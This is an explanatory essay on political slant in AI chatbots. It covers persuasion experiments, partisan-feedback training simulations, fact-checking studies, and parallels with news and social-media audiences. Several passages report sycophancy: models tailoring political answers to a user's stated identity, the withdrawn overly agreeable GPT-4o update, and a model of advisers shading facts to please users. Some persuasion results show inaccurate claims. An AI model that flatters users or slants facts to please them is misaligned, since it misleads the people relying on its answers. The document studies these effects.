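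For most of these models, what users reveal about themselves can matter more than which company's chatbot they use. On the Political Compass, rescaled to run from −2 to 2, the six models' usual scores ranged from −1.23 to −0.42, a spread of 0.81. A sentence identifying the user as a conservative Republican moved GPT-5 from −1.07 to 0.47, nearly twice that distance. GPT-4o moved less, from −1.12 to −0.50, and was the only one of the six that stayed on the left.

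This helps to explain why tests disagree so often. Brookings, Haslett and colleagues, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues all relied on multiple-choice questions from an unidentified person, a format that models associate with researchers. Their results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but they may not describe the answers a rancher in Texas gets after mentioning their politics. Changing the model's supposed identity seems to shift its answers less than changing the user's. When Haslett and colleagues told models that they were Chinese, their answers shifted only slightly. American party politics fills much of the text that models learn from, so they may be better at imitating a Republican than a Chinese citizen.

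For a company that sells a conservative chatbot, a rival this flexible is a bigger threat than one with fixed liberal opinions. In the Hotelling example, users could adjust the general model to their taste with a little effort. Here, a single sentence got conservatives most of the way to the answers they wanted, even from models whose developers say they want to avoid this. Users who dislike having to identify themselves, or who want the same answer whoever asks, would still have a reason to choose another model. But Törnberg and Schimmel didn't test Grok or Arya, so their study doesn't show whether a model sold for its opinions would keep them when the user was a progressive Democrat.

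## Do opinionated models change what their users think?

Rozado's worry about polarization and governments' hopes for soft power both depend on a model's slant affecting what people believe. A conversation could move users towards the model's view, strengthen a view they already hold, or correct a false belief. Researchers have repeatedly found that chatbots can change minds and correct false beliefs, though the effect of a single conversation mostly fades within months. There is less evidence that chatbots make people more extreme by agreeing with them.

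### Moving users towards the model's view

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell a chatbot to argue for a position. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, came closer to ordinary use. They first asked 31 models to vote on bills from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer questions from a large survey of American voters. Most models looked moderate compared with members of Congress but like strong Democrats compared with voters. Many also combined strong liberal and conservative views. Mistral Nemo, for example, was very liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but very conservative on gun control and the police. A model's average slant is therefore a poor guide to which way it might push someone on a particular issue.

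The researchers then asked 1,500 people recruited online about four policies each. For each question, a randomly chosen group of participants also got a chat box connected to a model with extreme views on that subject. Participants with a chat box typically spent just under four minutes on the question. Two-thirds of their messages asked for information, and only 3.5% asked what the model thought. Even so, chatting made people 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing, and it was no weaker among people who followed politics closely.

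An effect of 5 points means that about one person in twenty sided with the model but otherwise wouldn't have. Participants without a chat box answered in about 16 seconds, so those with one had more time to think, but extra time alone wouldn't bring people closer to the model's view. A bigger limitation is that Aldahoul and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the chat.

People may also pick up an opinion while a model helps them write. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one answer, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side. Early work on chatbots, such as *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), also found that voters moved towards the candidate the models favoured. UW News' *With just a few messages,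 biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025) reports that openly biased chatbots often try to persuade people by reframing a topic.

### When a model is told to persuade

An owner who wants to spread a view can go further and instruct the model to argue for it. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this before three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then chatted with a model that argued for one of them. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland. In the Polish experiment,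 stopping the model from citing facts reduced its effect by 78%.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They also point out that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore a chatbot. The participants knew the model would try to persuade them, which may have made some of them wary.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions for an average of nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model they list, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved average agreement by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up to one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

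The results suggest that small developers would lose little persuasive power by using smaller models, since a model ten times larger was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-weight models achieved without it. A political group with an open-weight model and enough recorded conversations could do the same. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point, so a partisan chatbot would gain little persuasive power from personalization. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

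*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or in competitions. The AI beat champion debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for weeks. It lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

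These experiments also followed people for longer than the earlier trials had. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect. But users would talk to an opinionated chatbot every week, and these experiments don't show whether small effects add up or whether users eventually stop being persuaded.

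The evidence is less clear on how far these changes in opinion affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. In one of Hackenburg and Wagner's experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision.

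By contrast, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that talking to an AI adviser didn't change donations, although participants rated it more convincing than a human adviser. The results may differ because Claude was instructed to raise money, while the AI adviser was there to give advice. If so, the owner's instructions matter more than how convincing people find the model.

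### The Financial Times simulation

These trials show that models can change people's views, but a buyer or regulator would also want to know in which direction each company's chatbot shifts users' views in ordinary conversation. In March 2026, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure this by having popular chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users. Half of these users were given no political background and half were given beliefs based on those of real Americans, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site.

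Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, reports that Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. All four drew simulated users away from the extremes. Grok pushed most users to the right but pulled conservative hardliners back towards the centre, while the other three pushed most users to the left but pulled those on the far left back towards the centre. This remained true when the chatbots knew the user's politics.

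The users were simulated, so the test can show where a conversation leads but not whether a real person would change their mind. A simulated hardliner may be persuaded by a good argument more easily than a real one whose friends and family share the same politics. The direction in which Grok pushed users is also less certain than the result suggests, because Grok still leaned left overall in Schaul's audit three months later.

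### Telling people what they already believe

A chatbot that agrees with every user doesn't push them all in the same direction. Törnberg and Schimmel found that most models shifted their answers to suit the user, but they didn't test Grok. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested Grok as part of 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers. In each conversation, the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question, then pressed twice for a direct answer.

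On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

- GPT took a position and matched it to the user's politics, whatever they were.
- Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.
- Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't adopt their views.
- Gemma, a model from Google, refused to take a side with anyone.

All six systems agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of agreeing. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every user. Grok was the most willing to accommodate climate sceptics. It also adapted its position on gun control to users' politics before they had mentioned the subject.

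Grok therefore resists liberal users' views to some extent, as a model sold for its own views would have to. But Grok 3 accommodated liberals on abortion, and by Grok 4.3 the model had stopped doing so while still agreeing with conservatives. A customer who valued Grok for not giving way to its users would find that it resists mainly liberals.

Timoneda's users were scripts too, so the audit measures what chatbots tell people and can't show the effect on their beliefs. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, use a mathematical model to work out what that effect might be. In their model, an AI has more information than the user about a fact that matters to them. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

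In Egorov and Sonin's model, sophisticated users learn less from an adviser that tries to please them, even though they aren't fooled. They can correct for the predictable bias, but the advice varies less with the facts. An example with invented numbers shows roughly why. Suppose someone who supports a higher minimum wage asks how many jobs it would eliminate, and the true answer is either zero or 40,000. An honest adviser would say which, but one that also tries to please might reduce 40,000 to 20,000. A user who knows about this habit can double the figure. However, real advice often comes in vague phrases such as "some jobs", and the closer the two answers are, the harder they are to tell apart.

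Users who underestimate the AI's incentive to please fare worse because they mistake agreement for information. For example, a supporter and an opponent of the minimum wage could ask the same question and come away with different beliefs about its effect on jobs. Less-informed people most need accurate advice, but the advice they get is less informative and more slanted than what better-informed people get.

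Egorov and Sonin also conclude that the distortion does the most damage when people's wishes and expectations differ, which goes against the usual idea of an echo chamber. The AI probably has little incentive to reassure a minimum-wage supporter who already thinks the policy is harmless, whereas a supporter who suspects it will lead to job losses would benefit more from a comforting answer and has more room to change their belief. An auditor could check for this by varying users' hopes and expectations separately. Timoneda's scripts revealed a political identity, which is a clue to both.

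### Whether agreement makes people more extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the effect of agreement on real choices. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, giving to a stranger and supporting public policies. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Chance then determined whether they talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more flattering one, or decided without a chat. The researchers measured polarization as

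average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it reduced polarization by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas most of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted an increase. With the more flattering chatbot, most of the reduction disappeared, but people weren't significantly more polarized than with no chat.

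The likely explanation is that even a flattering answer contains facts and objections the user hadn't considered. Participants made more accurate choices on tasks with a right answer, which supports this explanation. In Egorov and Sonin's terms, the ordinary chatbot tilted its advice but still passed on enough information to help.

Most of these decisions had little to do with party politics, where people's views are firmer. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study by Rathje and colleagues, which found that standard models did not affect attitudes on four highly polarized political issues, but models told to be especially sycophantic sometimes did. In Lin's election experiment, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a chatbot that supported the candidate a person already preferred strengthened that preference only slightly, and it had a larger effect on people who initially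 opposed the candidate it supported.

A chatbot's agreement with its user may do more harm over a long relationship than in one session. Timoneda cites research showing that models give in two to three times as much during a sustained argument as when asked a direct question. Even so, current evidence better supports the fear that a chatbot will change someone's mind than the fear that it will harden their existing views.

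### Correcting false beliefs

A slanted model can still be useful if it corrects its users' mistakes. In *@Grok Is This True*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected nearly 1.7 million requests that people made from February to September 2025 for Grok and Perplexity to fact-check posts on X. The two chatbots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

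On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies on X matched human fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. Human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time, so the chatbots were less reliable than professionals, though the professionals also disagreed often.

The researchers then showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew Grok had written, which did not happen when Perplexity was named. The partisan bots tested by He and colleagues could correct people on either side, but those bots had no famous owner. Musk's reputation may limit whom Grok can correct, as it seems to affect who uses it.

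In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) created such a reputation to test its effect. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

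That figure may overstate ChatGPT's effect. The researchers chose participants who held a mistaken view, and some of these people would probably have given a milder answer the second time anyway. Comparing groups avoids this problem. Before the chat, some participants read a warning that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on data skewed towards the other party's sources, and saw a picture of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement with the mistaken view fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than among participants who got no warning. Among people who had held the mistaken view strongly, 22% reversed it completely after the warning, compared with 34% without one.

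People who read the warning wrote more and argued back at the chatbot. A company that advertises its model's politics gives people on the other side a similar warning, so it should expect more resistance from them, including when the model is right. But nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's effect remained despite the warning, so knowing about a slant is only a partial defence.

### Whether rival models cancel each other out

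Slanted models may balance one another, as LeCun's comparison with newspapers suggests, but that depends on who uses which model, because in the trials, people shifted their views more when a chatbot disagreed with them than when it agreed.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that half the population is on the left and half on the right, and that there are two partisan models. A conversation with the opposing side's model moves people 3 points towards the other side, which is in the range Lin and colleagues found in the United States. A conversation with their own side's model moves them 1 point further out, which is only a guess, since the reports describe that effect as slight. If a share *q* of each group chooses its own side's model, the gap between the groups changes by

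2 × [*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 3].

| Share choosing their own side's model | Change in the gap between left and right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points narrower |
| 60% | 1.2 points narrower |
| 75% | no change |
| 100% | 2 points wider |

The two models attract equal numbers of people, so their effects on the average opinion cancel out in every row, but their effects on the gap between the two sides do not. If 60% of people used a model on their own side, as the experiment on party and choice suggests, rival models would bring people slightly closer together. If everyone did, the models would move them further apart.

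Real users may not divide so evenly. In He and colleagues' experiment, 89% of liberals but only 64% of conservatives chose the bot on their own side. With those shares, the gap would barely change, but both groups would move about half a point to the left because the left-leaning bot was more popular. If models are openly labelled, people may also discount the opposing side's model. With a 28% discount, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the gap starts to widen once about 68% of people choose their own side, instead of 75%.

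The models' effects also cancel out only if they push in different directions. In Burn-Murdoch's simulation, three of the four chatbots, including the most popular, pushed towards the centre-left. Competition between ChatGPT and Gemini would do little to offset a lean they share. Aldahoul and colleagues add that many people may not know a model's political reputation, or may choose the cheapest model regardless. These people could be influenced by a slant they did not choose.

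The total effect on an electorate is probably modest for now. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used AI for political information. If one conversation moved 5% of those voters to the model's side on some issue, as in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, that would be about 0.65% of the electorate, and most of the effect would probably fade. The shift could still decide a close vote, and more people use chatbots now than in 2024.

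Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors point out that if both sides of a campaign can use equally persuasive AI, the companies that supply it gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Open-weight models would weaken that control.

Users can't be relied on to reject a persuader that gets its facts wrong. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought it had made things up. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, yet still persuaded people. Warnings can help a little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short, general warning that named no party, which a neutral body could show to every user. A company has more reason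 than a neutral body to warn people about a competitor's model, but its warnings would also make them more resistant to that model's accurate corrections.

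## Do models drift apart as they learn from their own users?

The calculation of rival models' combined effects assumed that each model's slant stays the same. But developers keep training their models, partly on feedback from users. If conservatives gather on one model and liberals on another, each model could learn mostly from one side and move towards that side's views. Törnberg and colleagues call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

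The spiral has three steps: people choose models partly by their politics, each model learns from the people who chose it, and the wider gap between the models makes the next round of choices more political. The experiment on party and choice supports the first step. Törnberg and colleagues tested the second by training models, but they could only simulate the third.

In 'expanding on sycophancy', OpenAI discusses an overly agreeable GPT-4o update that it withdrew. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward in training, which may have contributed to the problem. User feedback can therefore change a model's behaviour within a single update, although the problem OpenAI reported was flattery, not a political shift.

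### Training identical models on partisan feedback

Törnberg and colleagues gave two copies of the same model feedback from opposite audiences, simulated Democrats for one and simulated Republicans for the other. They used multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, which record how Democrats and Republicans answered, and picked the 500 training questions that divided the parties most. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and 50 simulated users compared them. Each simulated user preferred the answer most popular with real members of their party and rejected the least popular one.

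One copy's audience was 90% Democratic and the other's was 90% Republican. The researchers trained both with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. They repeated the procedure five times for each of three open-weight models.

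| Model | Parameters | New questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 40.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 20.6% |

Some of these differences may come from chance in training rather than politics, and the researchers didn't train pairs on identical audiences to measure how much. The direction of the differences is better evidence that the audience's politics had an effect. In all five runs for every model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, a given model would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing this in all five runs.

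The feedback also affected subjects it hadn't covered. The researchers divided the questions into four broad topics, such as foreign policy and economic policy, removed one topic from training and tested the copies on it. The two copies of Qwen disagreed on 39.8% of the questions, or 33.7% with different instructions, and the copy with the Democratic audience still gave the more Democratic answers. Mistral showed a steady partisan shift mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies disagreed with each other, but not consistently along party lines. Qwen seems to have learned that certain opinions go together, so feedback about taxes could change its answers about immigration.

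The results depend heavily on how intensively the developer trains the model. With one pass through the data instead of two, and adjustments a third as large at each step, the copies of Qwen disagreed on only 3.1% of the questions and the copies of Mistral on 3.8%.

Mixing the audiences also kept the copies together. In a test with an even smaller version of Qwen, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the general population:

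| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With the same small model, increasing the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 20 to 50 raised disagreement from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%, even though the audience's politics stayed the same. But the researchers ran each condition only once. The condition with 20 users and no pooling appears in both tests and produced 26.9% disagreement in one and 31.9% in the other, so a difference of five points could be chance. The drop to 3.8% is much too large to be chance. The 3.8% figure is also a rough estimate of how often two copies disagree by chance, so the 3% to 4% found under weaker training is hard to distinguish from no effect.

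### A market in which users and models react to each other

To see what happens over many rounds, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models on a political scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, while the models start near the centre with small random differences. A user at position *x* gives model *m*, at position *z*ₘ, a value of

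*U*ₘ = −*α*|*x* − *z*ₘ| + *ρ*.

The first part is the user's sensitivity to politics, *α*, multiplied by the distance between user and model. The second, *ρ*, is a bonus that counts only if the user chose the same model last time. The probability of choosing model *m* is

*P*ₘ = exp(*U*ₘ) / [exp(*U*₁) + exp(*U*₂) + exp(*U*₃) + exp(*U*₄)],

so users favour the closest model but don't always pick it. Each model then moves according to

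*z*(next) = *z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*.

Here *f* is the average feedback from the model's current users, *η* is how quickly the model learns from that feedback, and *λ* is how strongly the developer pulls the model back to the centre. Anthropic's training for even-handedness is an example of such a pull.

Suppose that a model has a fixed audience, 90% from the right-hand group and 10% from the left-hand one. Their average position is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a pull of 0.01, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.016 in the first round. Its steps then get smaller, and it stops when the two forces balance:

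*z* = *ηf* / (*η* + *λ*) = (0.05 × 0.32) / 0.06 ≈ 0.27.

With a stronger pull of 0.05, the model settles at 0.16. The experiment on party and choice suggests an audience split closer to 60/40 than 90/10. A 60/40 audience would average only 0.08, and with the weaker pull the model would settle near 0.07.

A fixed audience therefore produces limited drift and no spiral. A spiral requires the audience to become more lopsided as the model moves, as happened in the main simulation. The models nearly always kept their initial left-to-right order as they separated, so small chance differences at the start decided which side each model ended up serving. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each model learned from a random set of users, most of the separation disappeared.

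### When differences grow and when they fade

A simpler market with two models shows where the tipping point lies. Put the models at −*d* and *d*, and put every user at exactly −0.4 or 0.4. With no habit bonus, the earlier formula for the gap in choices, tanh(*αd*), means that the right-hand model's audience averages 0.4 × tanh(*αd*). While *d* is small, tanh(*αd*) is almost the same as *αd*, so the models move apart if *η*(0.4*αd* − *d*) is greater than *λd*. Dividing by *ηd* gives

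0.4*α* > 1 + *λ*/*η*.

Differences between models grow when users care enough about politics and the models learn quickly compared with the pull to the centre, and fade otherwise. Törnberg and colleagues converted their training results into learning rates of about 0.018 for weaker training and up to 0.07 for stronger.

| Case | Learning rate (*η*) | Pull to the centre (*λ*) | Sensitivity (*α*) needed for differences to grow |
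|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker training | 0.018 | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| Main simulation | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| Fastest learning | 0.07 | 0.01 | 2.9 |
| Main simulation with a stronger pull | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

People's choices in the experiment fit a sensitivity between 1.03 and 4.03, depending on the task and on how different the models seemed to them. Only the top of that range is high enough for a spiral in this simple market. Törnberg and colleagues use 4.0 in their main simulation and acknowledge that it is near the upper end. Their own simulations, with four models and a spread of users, likewise produced growing differences under some plausible assumptions but not others.

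Habit makes models more likely to drift apart, because users who have moved to a model they like tend to stay and keep giving it feedback. If users return to the same model as often as people in the experiment did, that could be enough to make models diverge in a borderline market.

Even when drift between the models reinforces itself, it eventually stops. In the two-model market with a sensitivity of 4.0, a learning rate of 0.05 and a pull of 0.01, the models settle about 0.26 either side of the centre, and 89% of each group uses the model closer to it. Users would be heavily sorted, but each model would be closer to the centre than its typical user.

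### How close this is to real chatbots

Törnberg and colleagues designed the training experiment to make an effect visible, not to estimate how large it is today. The simulated Democrats all backed their party's most popular answer, whereas real Democrats often disagree with each other. Real users also give feedback on recipes and computer code, which probably dilutes any political signal. The models were small by commercial standards, and the three results show no clear pattern by model size, so the results are a poor guide to what would happen in a much larger model.

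Nobody has yet tested whether users would react to the differences that partisan feedback produces. Törnberg and colleagues suggest testing this by letting people choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which. The result could well count against the theory, since conservatives who didn't know which model they were reading liked Grok's answers no more than GPT's. If Republicans choose Grok because of Musk, a change in its answers won't attract many more of them. Grok could still learn from a mostly Republican audience, but it would drift a certain distance and stop, as in the example with the fixed audience.

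Most of today's models lean the same way politically, so there is little sign that learning from their own users is driving them apart. Grok differs on some issues, but researchers at Chalmers University of Technology link this to what Musk has said he wants from it. The clearest political difference so far therefore seems to have come from an owner's decisions.

### Whether specialised models serve people better

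Computer scientists have studied the same loop without the politics, and they disagree about whether it is harmful. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) modelled groups of users who move towards whichever service makes the fewest errors for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. They proved that in any stable outcome, meaning one that survives small disturbances, each group ends up with a single service. They regard this as mostly good, because the division of users with the lowest total error is one of the stable outcomes and adding services tends to improve predictions for everyone.

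*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because it allows for loyalty. In its model, a user goes to a favourite service with probability *τ*, regardless of quality, and otherwise picks the service with the lowest error. When *τ* is at least one half, some markets end up with a service that suits its own users perfectly but is arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though there is a model that would serve everyone well. The service gets no data from the people it serves badly, so it can't learn how to win them over. Narang and colleagues call this the "overspecialization trap".

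Neither result applies neatly to political questions. An "error" in these models is a prediction that doesn't fit the user, which makes sense for film recommendations. For a chatbot trained on approval, an error could just be an answer the user dislikes. A market that gave every conservative and every liberal agreeable answers would then count as a success in Dean and colleagues' terms, even if half of those answers were wrong.

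### What happened to audiences for news and social media

People feared that the internet would separate news audiences too. Economists measure this separation with an isolation index. They calculate how conservative the audience is at the outlets the average conservative uses, and subtract the same figure for the average liberal. The index is 0 if everyone uses the same outlets and 100 if conservatives and liberals have no outlets in common.

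Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, found that online news was more segregated than most offline news but much less segregated than people's face-to-face contacts. Gentzkow puts the segregation index at 7.5 for the internet, 1.8 for broadcast television, 3.3 for cable and 10.4 for national newspapers. Visitors to partisan sites typically read plenty of moderate ones too.

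Later research found more separation on television than online. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) tracked tens of thousands of Americans from 2016 to 2019 and counted those who spent at least half their news time on one side's partisan sources. About 17% did so through television and about 4% online. Only 21% of people with a left-leaning online diet, and 29% of those with a right-leaning one, still had it the next month, while television viewers were several times more likely to keep theirs.

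Chatbot use may be more like watching television than browsing the web. Someone reading news online can visit ten sites in an evening, but most people in the experiment on party and choice went back to the same model. If so, the low figures for the web are less reassuring about chatbots than they seem.

Television also offers the closest precedent for sources that move apart. *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news* (Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues, 2025) compared the topics and language of six American channels from 2012 to 2022. Fox News grew less like CNN and MSNBC, which grew more like each other. The three broadcast networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, stayed almost interchangeable. The study doesn't show that audiences caused these changes, but it suggests that a few sources can diverge while those with broad audiences stay similar.

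Social media users have sorted themselves politically across whole platforms. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) examined links to news sites on six platforms around the 2020 and 2024 US elections. On Twitter, now X, the share of links that went to left-leaning and centre-left outlets fell from 64% in 2020 to 44% in 2024. In 2024, the outlets that got the most attention on Bluesky, a newer rival, were more like Twitter's in 2020 than X's were. Users who stayed on Twitter changed their politics little on average, which suggests that the platform changed mainly because different people were using it.

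An earlier study, *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024), found that fringe platforms were more politically uniform than mainstream ones in 2020. One of the fringe platforms was Gab, run by the company behind Arya. If Gab trained Arya on feedback from its own network, the users giving that feedback could be nearly as one-sided as the audiences in the training experiment.

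How separate an audience looks also depends on what researchers count. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023) used data on 208 million Americans and found high segregation, which seemed to increase after Facebook's algorithm chose what to show them. Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, disputes that increase in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), noting that it appears when researchers group stories by website but not when they look at individual stories. Grouping by website also hides a lot of segregation, because liberals and conservatives can both use YouTube and watch entirely different videos. Separation may also do less harm than people fear. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that Facebook users saw a lot from like-minded sources without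 becoming more polarized as a result.

### Division inside one product

ChatGPT's users could be separated in the same way as YouTube's. Democrats and Republicans might keep using ChatGPT in equal numbers but get different answers, and counting users from each party would not reveal the difference.

Personalization weakens the spiral in two ways. If a model can match each user's politics, nobody has to leave it for one that suits them better. Feedback from a mixed audience can also teach the model to answer Democrats and Republicans differently without shifting its usual answers in either direction. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on an even mix of feedback from users labelled as Democrats or Republicans. Afterwards, switching the label changed between 19% and 24% of Mistral's answers but only 3% to 4% of Qwen's. In the main experiment, Mistral's copies had drifted apart least and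 Qwen's most, so adapting to individuals may partly replace drifting towards an audience. This is only tentative, because each model had just one training run.

A model can adapt to users' politics even if they don't state their party. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics and found that their positions changed when questions contained politically loaded terms and assumptions. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT remarks from invented people through its memory and custom instructions, and its answers moved towards the politics those remarks implied. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes agreeing with an opinion the user has stated from agreeing with one the model infers from the user's identity. Such inferences rely on stereotypes, so a Republican who supports abortion rights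 might get answers meant for one who opposes them.

The effect in ordinary accounts appears small for now. Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the US midterms for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). ChatGPT answered the same questions in each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to 3 (favouring Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory.

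Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. One went to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, and the raters scored it −3, compared with 0 for an answer without memory. More often, memory changed what an answer emphasised. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a real chat history usually changes answers much less than opening a prompt with "As a conservative Republican" does in a laboratory test.

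Small differences in what ChatGPT tells different users could still be harder to correct than large differences between Grok and Claude. People know that Grok and Claude are different products and can compare them, but two colleagues who both use ChatGPT have little reason to suspect that it has told them different things. The two kinds of difference can also add up if people first choose a model whose views they like and then get answers tailored to them.

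### Remedies and why rivals might resist them

A developer can weaken the spiral by changing how much each user's feedback counts. If 60% of a model's users are Republicans and 40% are Democrats, counting each Democrat's rating one and a half times gives both parties equal weight. But the developer would have to know or guess its users' politics, which many of them would dislike. The Democrats who use a mostly Republican model may also be unusual Democrats, so giving their ratings more weight wouldn't fully replace the feedback of those who stayed away.

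Törnberg and colleagues also suggest strengthening the pull to the centre and retraining a model on different mixes of users to test how far its answers move. A company can do both on its own. Outside auditors could run similar tests, but they would need access to the company's training process, because questioning a finished chatbot can show that its answers have moved but not why. They would also need to test accounts with different histories to detect any division among a single model's users.

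Pooling feedback is more effective in the experiments but harder to arrange. A company with one chatbot already pools feedback from all its users, but to stop Grok and Claude drifting apart, xAI and Anthropic would have to learn partly from the same people. They could do this without exchanging users' conversations by training on a shared public dataset of ratings. In the test with the small Qwen model, drawing half the feedback from the general population cut disagreement by nearly half, so even partial pooling could help. Someone would still have to decide whose preferences go into the shared dataset.

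Companies have good commercial reasons not to share their users' feedback, which is valuable to competitors. A company that trains towards the whole population may also please its existing customers less. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers, rivals move apart to avoid a price war, so a shared dataset that made chatbots more alike would put downward pressure on their prices. Törnberg and colleagues therefore think governments could help set common standards that don't require companies to hand over private data.

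Even without an agreement, copying between rivals could limit how far models drift apart. Narang and colleagues found that a service can escape the overspecialization trap by sending questions to other services and learning from their answers, provided that it copies a good market leader or that most of the services it copies are good. Chinese developers that train on Claude's answers are doing something similar, and Anthropic objects. If the leading companies stop this, they will protect their investment but also remove something that keeps models alike.

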